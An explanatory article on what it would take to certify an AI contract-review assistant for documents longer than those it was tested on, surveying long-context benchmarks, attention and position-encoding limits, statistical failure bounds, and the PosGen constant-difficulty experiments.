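# Certifying that AI assistants are reliable on documents longer than those they were tested on

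## What would it mean to certify an assistant for documents longer than those tested?

An AI assistant that reads documents runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a lot of text to predict what comes next. Before an organisation relies on such an assistant, someone usually measures how often it answers correctly on a set of sample documents. The documents it later has to read may well be longer than any of the samples.

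Suppose a law firm uses an assistant to review contracts. The firm tested it on documents of up to 128,000 tokens (a token is a little shorter than an English word) and was satisfied with the results. Then a client starts sending 400,000-token files that combine master agreements, amendments, schedules and side letters. The assistant accepts these files, and its answers look just like the earlier ones. Certifying the assistant for the longer files would mean giving the firm good grounds for relying on those answers. What counts as good grounds depends partly on how a model processes long text.

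### Tokens, attention and position

A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that an English token averages about three-quarters of a word. By that measure, the firm tested documents of up to roughly 96,000 words and now receives documents of about 300,000. Different models divide the same text into tokens differently, so a length limit is exact only if it specifies which model's tokens it counts.

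The context window is the largest number of tokens a model accepts in one request. In its documentation page *Context windows*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the model's training text. The window must also hold the answer and any reasoning the model writes out first, so a 400,000-token bundle needs a window somewhat larger than 400,000 tokens. Anthropic also warns on that page that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows.

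Models draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. In its standard form, the model scores every earlier token against the current one, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. The weight on token *i* is e^(s_i) divided by the sum of e^(s_j) over all the tokens, where s is the score. Suppose one relevant token scores 12 and all the others score 0. The relevant token gets about 56% of the weight among 128,000 tokens and about 29% among 400,000, even though its score is the same. Real models make many such comparisons in parallel and can learn sharper scores, so this example doesn't predict how any of them will behave, but it shows how the amount of text alone can matter.

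Attention scores that depend only on what the tokens are ignore word order, which determines whether a contract has the supplier indemnify the customer or the customer indemnify the supplier. The position encoding supplies the order by adjusting the scores according to where tokens are or how far apart they are. RoPE (rotary position embedding), a widely used version, does this by rotating internal vectors through angles proportional to position. Training exercises the encoding only over the positions and distances that occur in the training sequences. In a 400,000-token bundle, a definition on the first page and a clause near the end that relies on it may be further apart than any two tokens in those sequences.

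### Four lengths

When people ask how long a document a model can handle, they may have any of four numbers in mind.

One is the trained length, the longest sequence used in training. Developers often do not disclose it, and when they do, sequences of that length can make up only a small part of the training. *TuringLLM* (2026) reports that a model called Turing-20B-A2B was trained for about 1.13 million steps on sequences of 4,000 tokens, then 5,000 steps at 32,000 and 5,000 more at 128,000. Each step covered about the same number of tokens. The trained length is 128,000, but fewer than one step in 200 used sequences that long.

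The accepted length is the size of the context window, and it can exceed the trained length. Turing-20B-A2B's developers extended its range to 512,000 tokens without further training by rescaling the position encoding. The accepted length can also depend on where a customer buys access. Anthropic lists a window of one million tokens for Claude Opus 4.8 on its own service but 200,000 on Microsoft Foundry, which is too small for the firm's bundles.

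The tested length is the longest input on which anyone measured performance. *HELM Long Context*, by Mai and Attia at Stanford, compared ten models with windows of 300,000 to 10 million tokens, but kept every input to 128,000 tokens or fewer so that it would fit all of them. For one model with a window of a million tokens, they listed no earlier long-context evaluation by its developer. They counted tokens by splitting the text at spaces, so their limit was really 128,000 words, which is about 170,000 of the tokens a model reads, by OpenAI's rule of thumb. A firm that counts the tokens a model reads can't compare its counts directly with theirs.

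The length in use is the length of what people send, here 400,000 tokens. The model may receive less, because software between the lawyer and the model may shorten the text. Anthropic, for example, offers a feature that automatically summarises the earlier parts of a long conversation. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at lengths up to a million tokens and cut the middle out of any input that exceeded a model's window. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but a contract assistant built that way would answer questions about a bundle whose middle the model never received. The firm should therefore record how many tokens of each bundle the model receives.

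These lengths need not come in any particular order. The company Arcee AI trained its model Trinity Large on sequences of 256,000 tokens, intended it for use at 512,000 and tested it at up to a million. It used a needle test, which hides a fact in long irrelevant text and asks the model to retrieve it. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 0.994 at 256,000 tokens, 0.976 at 512,000 and 0.42 at one million. Someone who had seen only the first two scores would have had little reason to expect the third. The law firm is in a similar position. It has good results up to one length and documents about three times as long, and it probably does not know the trained length.

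### What "certify" can mean

In the strictest sense, certifying the assistant would mean proving mathematically that it answers correctly on every document of some kind. Nobody has such a proof for a contract assistant. Even stating the theorem is hard, because a correct answer is one that a competent lawyer would accept, and that has no formal definition. Researchers do prove things about parts of models. In *Resonance RoPE*, Wang, Kobyzev and colleagues (2024) proved that, with a small change to RoPE, one group of the features that encode position takes only values at new positions that it already took within the trained length. This does not prove that the model answers correctly at those positions, and Wang and colleagues ran experiments to see how models performed there.

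A statistical bound requires less. The firm draws documents at random from the kind it expects to handle, lawyers check the assistant's answers, and the firm uses the number of failures to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. At 95% confidence, if the firm repeated the procedure many times with fresh samples, the limit would fall below the true rate at most one time in twenty. The lower the limit the firm wants, the more documents it needs. If it samples only documents of up to 128,000 tokens, the limit applies only to documents in that range, however many it checks. For a limit that holds at 400,000 tokens, the firm must sample documents of that length or find a separate argument that the assistant fails about as often on long documents as on short ones.

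"Certification" can also mean a documented case, which is a written argument for relying on a system for a stated purpose, with evidence for each step. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and rail write these documents and call them safety cases. A documented case can address matters that testing on a sample of documents can't settle, such as who reads the assistant's output before a client does, what happens when the provider replaces the model with a newer version, and what staff do with a bundle of 600,000 tokens. However, a documented case can run to many pages without including any figures.

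What the firm can realistically aim for is a documented case built around a statistical bound. Certification in this sense is a written claim that names the documents, the task, the lengths, the maximum failure rate and the level of confidence, with evidence for each. The firm's might read:

> The documents are bundles of English-language commercial supply agreements with their amendments and schedules, each 128,000 to 400,000 tokens long by the assistant's tokenizer. When a lawyer asks for every clause that lets the other party terminate on a change of control, the assistant omits or misstates at least one such clause in no more than 2% of bundles. This bound holds with 95% confidence.

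The 2% is the firm's own choice and should reflect how much harm a missed clause would do. The unit is also a choice, though it is easier to overlook. The claim counts a bundle as a failure if the assistant gets a single clause wrong, because one missed termination right can be enough to hurt the client. Suppose the assistant gets each clause wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. It will fail on about 5% of bundles with five such clauses and about 18% of bundles with twenty. Longer bundles tend to have more of these clauses, so the failure rate per bundle can rise steeply even if the accuracy per clause stays the same.

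If most of the bundles in the sample run to about 150,000 tokens, the assistant could meet the 2% limit over the whole range of lengths and still do badly at 400,000. The firm would have to report results for the longest bundles separately, or sample enough of them.

By comparison, the claim "supports one million tokens" contains very little information. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a new Google model in November 2026, and according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*, the million tokens cover input and output together. The firm learns from this what length the model accepts, but not how well it handles contracts or finds termination clauses, or how often its answers are wrong.

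Besides the window size, Google published a score of 95.2% on GraphWalks at lengths from 256,000 to a million tokens, according to NDTV Profit. GraphWalks gives a model a long list of links between points in a network and asks, for example, which points lie a certain number of steps from a starting point. The score is therefore tied to a specific task and a range of lengths that includes 400,000 tokens. But tracing links in a network is a different task from reading a supply agreement, and an average score doesn't show how often the model fails. Huang and colleagues, who use the same test, give partial credit for incomplete answers. Under that kind of scoring, an average of about 95% could mean that one answer in twenty was worthless and the rest perfect, or that nearly every answer left something out. On the firm's definition, the model would fail on 5% of documents in the first case and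 on nearly all of them in the second.

The word "reliable" is not specific enough on its own to certify an assistant. Subquadratic, which launched a model with a four-million-token window in December 2026, advertises "reliable retrieval across 4M tokens" in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026). The company supports this claim with a score on a synthetic benchmark, but gives no type of document and no failure rate that a buyer could hold it to.

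### Two explanations for a failure

Trinity Large's score fell from 0.976 at 512,000 tokens to 0.42 at a million. In the longer test, the model had to find the fact in twice as much filler and work at positions up to four times the trained length, rather than up to twice. We can't determine from the scores alone which change caused the drop, or whether it took both.

Wang and colleagues give two explanations for why a model works up to its trained length and fails beyond it. The first is that the task becomes harder. Later parts of a text usually depend on more of what came before, and a model trained on short sequences has only learned to combine a limited amount of information. In a contract bundle, for example, the master agreement may grant a termination right, one amendment may narrow it, a later amendment may restore part of it, and a side letter may exempt a subsidiary. For a contract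 assistant, the first explanation should also include search load, the amount of irrelevant text the model must search through to find what it needs. Search load grows with the bundle even when the answer depends on a single clause.

The other explanation is that the document contains positions the model cannot handle. Answering the question might require only a definition and one clause, as it would in a short contract, but the model might still fail to connect them because they are further apart than anything in its training. Wang and colleagues point out that the usual tests cannot distinguish the two explanations, because difficulty tends to rise with length in those tests.

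A firm should care why its assistant missed a clause, because the cause determines which evidence is useful. If the cause is the number of amendments, a 100,000-token bundle with just as many should produce the same mistakes, and the firm can look for them at lengths it already knows how to test. It can then send heavily amended bundles to a lawyer, whatever their length. If the cause is position, testing hard short bundles won't reveal the problem, and the assistant may get even the simplest question about a very long bundle wrong. In that case, the firm should watch the token count.

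The remedies also differ. Dividing a bundle into pieces of under 128,000 tokens keeps the model within the positions the firm has tested, though it may separate a clause from the definition it relies on. Dividing helps much less with a question that depends on six amendments spread across the bundle, because someone or something still has to combine the information from the pieces. An improvement after dividing doesn't prove that position was the cause, because each piece also contains less irrelevant text.

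Certification depends heavily on whether the firm can rule out the second explanation. If it had sound evidence that positions up to 400,000 cause its model no trouble, then results on difficult shorter bundles would help predict performance on the long ones, though the firm would still need to test the extra search load separately. Without that evidence, the shorter results are of very little use for predicting performance on the long bundles. Asking the provider for the trained length is worthwhile, but the provider may decline to answer, and even a trained length of a million tokens would leave open how much of the training took place near that length.

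## What do current long-context benchmarks measure, and does their difficulty grow with length?

The material used to lengthen a test input largely determines what the test measures. It may add information that the answer depends on, or it may give the model more text to search without changing the information needed. It may also put the evidence further from the question, or from other evidence that the model has to combine it with. Most tests combine at least two of these effects.

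The law firm's questions differ in the same way. Identifying which law governs the master agreement depends on one clause, however long the bundle is. Counting late orders requires checking every order, and finding contradictory clauses requires comparing clauses in pairs. A 128,000-token bundle with 400 clauses contains 79,800 pairs. A 400,000-token bundle with clauses of the same average length has 1,250 clauses and 780,625 pairs, so text about three times as long requires nearly ten times as many comparisons.

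### How much information the answer needs

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, use this distinction to classify three tests. They argue that how much text a model handles well depends on the task, because models fail at harder tasks at shorter lengths.

The simplest of the three is a needle test with 50 tasks. The needle stays the same size as the text grows, so only the amount of text to search and the possible distance to the needle increase. The design comes from RULER, a 2024 suite of synthetic tests that testers can generate at any length. According to Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, leading models now solve RULER's needle tasks reliably at a million tokens and beyond, though Trinity Large scored 0.42 at a million tokens.

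Failing a needle test is strong evidence against a model, since one that can't find a conspicuous sentence at 400,000 tokens has little chance of finding a termination clause. Passing is much weaker evidence in its favour, partly because the filler is so easy to tell apart from the needle. *GSM-∞* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on another RULER task, in which the model follows a value as the text passes it from one variable to the next. With inputs of 8,192 tokens, the open model Llama 3.1 70B scored 100% when given the full text. It still scored 82.4% and 98.4% with two retrieval systems that selected promising passages and discarded at least three-quarters of the text, leaving at most 2,048 tokens. Contract bundles are harder, because the irrelevant clauses look very much like the relevant ones.

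RULER also includes tasks such as finding the most frequent words, where the model must use the whole input. An average over the suite therefore mixes tasks that need a fixed amount of information with tasks that need more as the input grows. Anyone quoting a RULER score should say which tasks it includes.

OOLONG, the second test in the classification, requires information from nearly every line. The part that Zhang, Kraska and Khattab used contains a long list of short questions. The model has to label each question by the kind of thing it is about, then count or compare the labels. For example, the list might contain "Who wrote this opera?", "Where is the tallest dam?" and "Which city hosted the games?", and the model might have to say whether more questions are about people or places. The labels do not appear in the text, so searching for keywords helps little. Doubling the list doubles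 the information the answer depends on.

OOLONG-Pairs has 20 queries over the same kind of data as OOLONG, but the answers are lists of pairs. A simplified query would be to list every pair of entries that are both about places. The model has to consider nearly all the pairs, so the amount to process grows with the square of the length.

They ran GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a 272,000-token window, on all three tests at lengths starting from about 8,000 tokens. As inputs grew longer, its scores held up well on the needle test, fell faster on OOLONG, and fell fastest on OOLONG-Pairs, where the decline began at shorter lengths. In their main comparison, it scored 44.0 out of 100 on OOLONG at 131,000 tokens and 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs at only 32,000.

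The OOLONG-Pairs figure is an F1 score, which gives partial credit for lists that are incomplete or contain errors. Even with partial credit, GPT-5 scored almost zero. If *p* is the share of the listed items that are correct and *r* is the share of the correct items that the model listed, then F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*). A model that lists one of two correct items and nothing else has *p* = 1 and *r* = 0.5, which gives an F1 of about 0.67. Developers usually multiply the result by 100.

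Position probably doesn't explain that result, because the inputs were a quarter of the length at which the firm tested its assistant, and GPT-5 found needles in much longer ones. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab also had GPT-5 write programs instead of reading the input directly. The programs cut the text into pieces, sent pieces to a smaller model and assembled the results. On the same 32,000-token inputs, the score rose from 0.1 to 58.0. Shorter readings don't account for all of that gain, because a program can also reliably enumerate pairs. Still, the gain suggests that GPT-5 had trouble combining so much information in one pass. A firm would see this kind of failure on short bundles if it asked a question that required combining that much information.

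A task's initial difficulty is separate from how fast that difficulty grows with length. BrowseComp-Plus, another test in the same study, needs only a fixed number of documents for each answer, as a needle test does, but it is harder than finding one phrase because the model has to combine facts from several documents. Likewise, a question about the combined effect of four amendments could be difficult at every length without getting harder as the firm adds unrelated schedules.

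### MRCR and GraphWalks

Two tests that developers have used for their newer models are harder than a plain needle test. One is MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), in which the input is a long conversation where a user requests many pieces of writing and a model supplies them. Suppose the conversation contains, in order, a poem about rivers, an essay about rivers, a poem about bridges and another poem about rivers, and the final instruction is to reproduce the second poem about rivers. The model has to distinguish the river poems from the essay and the bridge poem, track their order, and copy the later one.

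*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) describes MRCR as an advanced needle test. Versions of MRCR differ in the number of matching pieces, for example two or eight. Within one version, that number stays fixed as the conversation grows, so the added length consists of more poems and essays that the model could confuse with the right one. The firm faces a similar problem when it wants the second of three amendments to a liability cap and the bundle is full of almost identically worded amendments to other clauses. MRCR does not test whether the model can work out what the cap is after all three amendments.

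GraphWalks, the network test on which Google reported a score for Gemini 4 Neon, uses one-way links, and the names of its points are meaningless strings of characters. Here is a miniature, with letters for the names:

> A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D, C→E, F→C, D→G

In the parents task, the model lists every point that links to a given point, which it can do with one search through the list of links. For C, the matching links are A→C and F→C, so the answer is A and F.

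In the breadth-first search task, the model works outwards from a starting point. To list the points two steps from A, it first finds the links that begin at A, which lead to B and C. It then finds the links that begin at B or C. Two of these lead to D and one leads to E, so the answer is D and E. The second search depends on the first, so a model that overlooks A→C will also miss E.

A longer GraphWalks input contains more links to search through. The benchmark's designer determines whether the answer also depends on more of them by choosing how many links each point has and how many steps the model must take.

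Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, gives these F1 scores:

| Task and length | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Breadth-first search, 256,000 tokens | 91.1 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
| Breadth-first search, 1 million tokens | 79.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 45.4 |
| Parents, 256,000 tokens | 99.96 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
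| Parents, 1 million tokens | 97.5 | 95.5 | 83.3 | 58.5 |

Between the two lengths, Mythos 5 lost 11.7 points on breadth-first search and about 2.5 on parents. Both tasks use the same kind of input and cover the same range of positions, so a general inability to use distant positions should have hurt performance on both. Mythos 5 could evidently still look up single links across a million tokens, but it had more trouble when one lookup depended on another.

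Small lookup errors compound over a long search, which could explain some of the difference. If each lookup succeeds 97.5% of the time and a search needs nine, all nine will succeed about 80% of the time, close to the score of 79.4 at a million tokens. At 256,000 tokens, the same calculation with a 99.96% success rate gives about 99.6%, but Mythos 5 scored 91.1. F1 is not a lookup success rate, so the calculation is only a rough guide. It suggests that chained searches caused problems that the one-step task did not reveal, even at the shorter length.

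The other models lost about as much on parents, which requires no chaining, as on breadth-first search. Opus 4.8 lost 16 points on parents and 17.8 on breadth-first search, while GPT-5.5 lost 31.6 and 28.3. Either a heavier search load or positions that the models handle badly could explain these losses. GraphWalks can't separate the two because both grow with the list.

These scores have other caveats. Anthropic corrected the scoring for problems whose right answer is an empty list and reworded the prompt to ask for points at exactly the stated number of steps. It took GPT-5.5's scores from OpenAI's own announcement, so the columns may not be strictly comparable. Customers cannot reproduce the million-token results through Anthropic's public service because the problems exceed its limit. The score of 99.96 also includes errors. In four of the five runs, Mythos 5 omitted one point from the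 answer to one problem, which is a failure by the firm's definition.

An outside tester can at least run every model the same way. Mai and Attia did so for *HELM Long Context*, but with inputs much shorter than the firm's longest bundles. Google's single score of 95.2% for Gemini 4 Neon doesn't show whether performance drops between 256,000 and a million tokens. GPT-5.5's score dropped by about 30 points over that range.

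Anthropic's later publications contain less information about length. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, list only ProgramBench under long context. In ProgramBench, a model receives a compiled program and its documentation and must write code that behaves the same way. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks, Fable 5 passed 86.3% and Opus 5 passed 85.4%. Anthropic argues that the test is close to practical use and notes that some attempts fill the whole million-token window.

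That is a reasonable argument for a company buying a coding assistant, but it doesn't help much with contracts. The subject is different, and the text in ProgramBench accumulates as the model works, whereas the tester sets the length of a needle test in advance. A difficult program may lead to a long attempt, so even if Anthropic published the results by length, a lower score on longer attempts might only mean that the programs were harder.

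Similar caution applies to Anthropic's statement, when it launched Fable 5, that the model "stays focused across millions of tokens" in long-running tasks. In the same passage, Anthropic refers to the model's use of its own notes, and it reports that saved notes improved the model's play in the card game Slay the Spire. Working from notes over a long session is a different task from finding every relevant clause in a 400,000-token contract received all at once.

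### Changing difficulty separately from length

To find out why scores fall, a tester needs to change one thing at a time. GSM-∞ (GSM-Infinite) comes closer to this than most tests. Zhou and colleagues generate school arithmetic problems from a network of quantities, with links showing which quantities depend on others. If tomatoes cost one dollar and eggs cost twice as much, finding the price of eggs takes one operation. Adding more quantities between the known price and the requested one increases the number of operations needed.

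Some long-context benchmarks lengthen a problem by adding quantities that the answer does not need. For example, a sentence saying that cheese costs three dollars more than eggs looks relevant because it mentions eggs, but the price of eggs does not depend on it. The added quantities are defined in terms of the original ones, never the reverse, so the answer stays the same. Because the extra sentences share words and subject matter with the useful ones, a retrieval system can no longer easily tell them apart.

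A tester can therefore keep the number of operations fixed and lengthen the problem, or keep the length fixed and add operations. Zhou and colleagues tested 17 models without added sentences and 10 with them. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of operations increased. At the same number of operations, it also fell as the added text grew. The scores are of little use to the firm because the models date from early 2025 or before, and the lengths the team compared for one of them, Qwen2.5-72B, only went up to 32,000 tokens. The result still matters because it separates the effect of length from the effect of the number of operations, which OOLONG changes together.

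A tester can only partly separate a problem's length from the number of operations it requires. A problem with many operations takes a certain amount of text to state, so an arbitrarily hard problem can't fit into a short input. Lengthening a problem without adding arithmetic gives the model more text to search and spreads the useful sentences further apart. If accuracy then falls, either change could be the cause.

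PredicateLongBench instead holds the length roughly constant. Jain and Velingker give a model a list of words about 128,000 tokens long and ask for a run of neighbouring words that satisfies a rule. In the list "pear, apple, cedar, maple, birch", the longest run in alphabetical order is "apple, cedar, maple". Each full-size synthetic list contains one correct run of five words, and each version of the task has 100 lists.

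Several variants make the task harder. One requires the model to compare each word with its neighbour, rather than only check whether each word contains certain letters. Another adds eight decoys, which are runs in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair. A third uses shorter words, so more of them fit into the same number of tokens and the model has more possible runs to consider. Similarly, a 400,000-token contract bundle made up of thousands of short price entries gives the assistant many more items to check than one made up of a few hundred long clauses.

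Jain and Velingker tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The closed models did quite well on several of the basic tasks, but scores generally fell sharply as the tasks got harder. Greater length can't explain the falls on the synthetic lists, which stayed at about 128,000 tokens. The team capped each response at 16,000 tokens by default, which may have cut short some models that needed longer to reason.

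Jain and Velingker asked models either for any run that satisfied the rule or for all such runs. Each list contained exactly one, so the correct answer was the same, but a model asked for all of them had to make sure it had not missed another. Most models were much less accurate when asked for all runs, but Opus 4.6 was considerably more accurate. The firm's question also asks for all the change-of-control clauses. Although the answer may consist of three clauses, the assistant has to rule out every other clause in the bundle, and that work grows with length. A test that asks for one known clause will probably overstate how well the assistant does the firm's real task.

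These designs support different claims, even when the scores look alike:

| Test | What changes as the input gets longer | What a high score supports at the tested length |
|---|---|---|
| Needle test | More text to search, and evidence that may be further away | The model can find a distinctive fact at the depths tested |
| MRCR with a fixed number of matches | More text that resembles the answer | The model can tell similar passages apart by their order and copy the right one |
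| GraphWalks, parents | More links to search | The model can collect all the direct matches for a name |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first search | More links to search, at each of several steps | The model can use the results of one search to carry out the next |
| OOLONG | More information needed, in proportion to length | The model can classify and count items throughout the input |
| OOLONG-Pairs | More information needed, in proportion to the square of length | The model can compare items throughout the input |
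| GSM-∞ with operations held fixed | More related but unnecessary facts | The model can do a stated amount of arithmetic despite those facts |
| PredicateLongBench, synthetic lists | Nothing, because the length stays at about 128,000 tokens | The model can handle a particular kind of search at that length |

None of the tests in the table moves the task to later positions while keeping both the information needed and the search load constant. Wang and colleagues designed a small test, PosGen, to keep the information needed constant at every position.

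### Why average loss does not settle the matter

Developers can also test a model without questions or answers, by running it over a long text and recording the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so a token given a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7 and one given 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. Perplexity, which many papers report, is *e* raised to the power of the average loss.

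If loss plotted against position stays low at 400,000 tokens, that does not show that the model handles that length well, because later tokens have more helpful text before them. By the end of a bundle, the parties' names, the defined terms and the drafter's habits have appeared many times, which makes most of the wording easier to predict. Later tokens may also depend on more of the earlier text, which would make them harder to predict.

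These effects can cancel out. If the extra context lowers the average loss at late positions by 0.1 and trouble with those positions raises it by 0.1, the curve will be flat. The curve would also be flat for a model that had no trouble with late positions but gained nothing from the extra context. A rising curve is ambiguous too, because the later text may be harder to predict.

Averaging loss over all tokens can also hide failures on the few that depend on distant text. Most tokens in a contract are easy to guess from the few words before them. Suppose that only 200 tokens in a 400,000-token bundle depend on a distant clause, and that the model's probability for each of those falls from 0.5 to 0.01. The average loss over the bundle rises by about 0.002 and perplexity by about 0.2%. These changes are too small to notice on a graph, but the 200 tokens might include every figure the client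 cares about.

Jain and Velingker cite earlier studies that found a large gap between perplexity and performance on long-context tasks. They also describe LongPPL, a version of perplexity that gives more weight to tokens that depend on distant text. The weighting helps with the averaging problem, but those tokens may still depend on more information the later they come. Loss can still help detect failures, since a jump just beyond a certain length on ordinary text probably means something has gone wrong there. But a smooth curve would not be enough reason for the firm to rely on the assistant.

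### What the benchmarks and the developers leave out

If performance depends on where the evidence appears, what surrounds it and how long the input is, a good test should vary all three. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 11 long-context benchmarks in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* and found none that varied all three for reasoning tasks, which require the model to work something out after finding the evidence.

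Retrieval tests commonly control where the evidence appears in the text. The original needle test places a fact at a range of depths, and RULER lets the tester choose the depths. Two synthetic reasoning tests control position to some extent. BABILong, which hides the facts needed for a simple inference in a long text, treats position as a secondary concern, and LongReason compares only two positions for the question, before and after the background text. InfiniteBench controls position in its retrieval tasks but not in its tasks on natural documents. The other six, including LongBench and SCROLLS, leave the evidence wherever the source or the data preparation put it.

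Natural documents have an advantage for a law firm because they resemble what it receives. However, a good average score on them may hide a weakness at some positions in the input. If most of the test questions depend on the opening pages, a model that handles the middle poorly will still do well. The firm may then first discover the weakness when it works on a bundle whose crucial amendment is on page 400. In later experiments, Zhang, Huang and colleagues moved a task from the end of the input to the middle.

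Zhang, Huang and colleagues also checked what four developers had published by 10 May 2026 about their leading models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1. They looked for seven families of long-context benchmarks and found none of them in the main results tables: needle tests, RULER, LongBench, HELMET, InfiniteBench, BABILong and LOFT. For seven benchmarks that test coding or agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, the four models had 20 of the 28 possible entries.

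Four of the missing long-context results appear elsewhere, but not for the models that customers use. DeepSeek gave a LongBench score for its base model, the version before the training that turns it into an assistant. GLM-5.1's developer reported results on needle tests, RULER and HELMET for a much smaller model it had used to compare designs.

The count of zero covers less than it might seem to. The seven families do not include MRCR, GraphWalks or OOLONG, so Anthropic's table of GraphWalks scores by length would not have counted. They do include LongBench, which does not control position, according to the same audit. All four developers are Chinese, and the audit did not cover Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. Developers may also have had an innocent reason to drop the older tests. If leading models solve RULER's needle tasks at a million tokens, another near-perfect score does little to help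 customers choose between models. It would still help the firm judge whether a particular model can use evidence at 400,000 tokens, provided that the developer reported the results for each depth separately.

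## What can a test show if its difficulty stays the same at every position?

If every answer in a test takes the same amount of work, harder work can't explain why a model begins to fail on longer inputs. Wang and colleagues designed PosGen around this idea. A fixed rule generates a sequence of numbers, and the model predicts each number from the ones before it. The rule uses as many earlier tokens for the 20th number as for the 200th, which makes PosGen a constant-difficulty test.

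### How PosGen generates its sequences

The rule is a function *h* that computes the next token from *j* + *k* earlier ones. The *k* tokens are always the most recent, and the tester chooses one of three patterns to determine where the *j* tokens come from. Wang and colleagues' experiments set *j* = 1 and *k* = 3 and used the numbers from 0 to 16 as tokens. Their *h* adds the four numbers and gives the remainder after division by 17.

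In the recursive pattern, each new number is the remainder when the sum of the previous four is divided by 17. If a sequence starts 3, 5, 2, 11, the sum is 21, so the next number is 4. Then 5 + 2 + 11 + 4 = 22, which gives 5, and the next two numbers are 5 and 8.

In the chain-of-thought pattern, each new number depends on the latest three and on the very first number, here 3. The pattern is named after the practice of having a model write out its reasoning, where each step follows from the last few steps and the original question. The same start gives 4 again, then 3 + 2 + 11 + 4 = 20, which gives 3, and then 4 and 14. In a 256-token sequence, the first number is four places back from the first new number and 255 places back from the last.

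The semi-recursive pattern combines the latest three numbers with an earlier one whose distance changes as the sequence goes on. Wang and colleagues modelled it on the task of joining the last letters of a list of words, where the model must track its progress and return to the list for each new word. Their formula doesn't quite match this description. Read literally, with *j* = 1 and *k* = 3, it always selects the number three places back, which is already one of the latest three. A rule that fits could take the extra number from about halfway along. For place *l*, counting from zero, it could use the number at place (*l* − 4)/2, rounded down. The example would then continue 4, 3, 6, 1, and by the end of a 256-token sequence the extra number would be 130 places back.

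### What the small models got right

Wang and colleagues trained small models with two layers of attention, each on a single pattern, using 10,000 sequences of 64 tokens. They tested the models on 1,000 sequences of 256 tokens and scored only the predictions beyond the 64th token. No test sequence started with the same four numbers as a training sequence, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising. They repeated each experiment five times from different random starting points. Random guessing would be right one time in 17, or about 6%.

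They compared RoPE with YaRN, a method that rescales RoPE for longer inputs, and tried both with and without Resonance, their own adjustment to the encoding. These are the average accuracies at the unseen positions, in percent:

| Position encoding | Recursive | Chain-of-thought | Semi-recursive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RoPE | 65.3 | 69.6 | 18.0 |
| RoPE with Resonance | 62.6 | 75.3 | 29.8 |
| YaRN | 95.9 | 98.7 | 33.7 |
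| YaRN with Resonance | 98.3 | 99.6 | 48.5 |

With plain RoPE, the models did much better than chance past the 64th token, but they were not reliable there. With YaRN, they nearly solved the first two patterns. On the semi-recursive pattern, even the best version was wrong more than half the time.

Resonance helped in five of the six comparisons. In the recursive pattern with RoPE it did slightly worse, by 2.7 points, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the parts of RoPE that Resonance doesn't change. The difference could also be noise. They report a variance of 0.43 for the score of 65.3, and they give all results in percentages. If they calculated the variance from percentages, the standard deviation across the five runs is about 0.7 points. If they calculated it from proportions and then converted it, the standard deviation is about 6.6 points, and the difference means very little.

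Wang and colleagues don't report accuracy within the first 64 positions, so a reader can't tell how well each model had learned its pattern before the positions became unfamiliar. This makes the scores harder to interpret, especially for the semi-recursive pattern. A score of 18% could come from a model that never learned where to find the extra number, even in a 64-token sequence.

They also chose the training settings that gave YaRN its best results on the semi-recursive pattern at 256 tokens, and they set YaRN's rescaling for that length before training began. The models never trained on the later positions, but the researchers considered those positions when making these choices. A provider that has never tried its model on 400,000-token contracts hasn't had that advantage.

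### Do the failures come only from unseen positions?

Wang and colleagues say that models fail on PosGen only because they have trouble with new positions. The amount of information needed does stay constant, but the model has to search through more tokens as the sequence gets longer. It must pick out four tokens from 64 at the end of a training sequence and from 256 at the end of a test sequence.

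The recursive pattern shows why this is a problem for the claim. With RoPE, the attention score between two tokens depends on what they are and how far apart they are. The four numbers the model needs are just as close at place 250 as at place 50, so it has seen the relevant distances in training. If the model goes wrong, the irrelevant tokens are probably the cause. They may get misleading scores because some are further away than any token was in training, or there may be too many of them.

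Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that adding tokens is enough on its own to eventually stop softmax, the standard formula for turning attention scores into weights, from concentrating weight on any one token, provided the scores stay within a fixed range. If that range has width *d*, no token among *n* can get more than e^*d* / (e^*d* + *n* − 1) of the weight, and this limit shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

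How soon this matters depends on *d*. Veličković and colleagues measured *d* in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, as it read about 4,000 tokens of code. The average across the model's attention heads (its separate attention calculations) was 5.69. A head with that value can put at most 82% of its weight on one token out of 64, and at most 54% on one out of 256. PosGen's models may have had larger values, but a fourfold increase in length is enough to make a difference. The largest value in Gemma 2B was 14.78. That head could still put 95% of its weight on one token among 128,000 and 87% on one among 400,000, so the theorem by itself gives the law firm no reason to expect a collapse.

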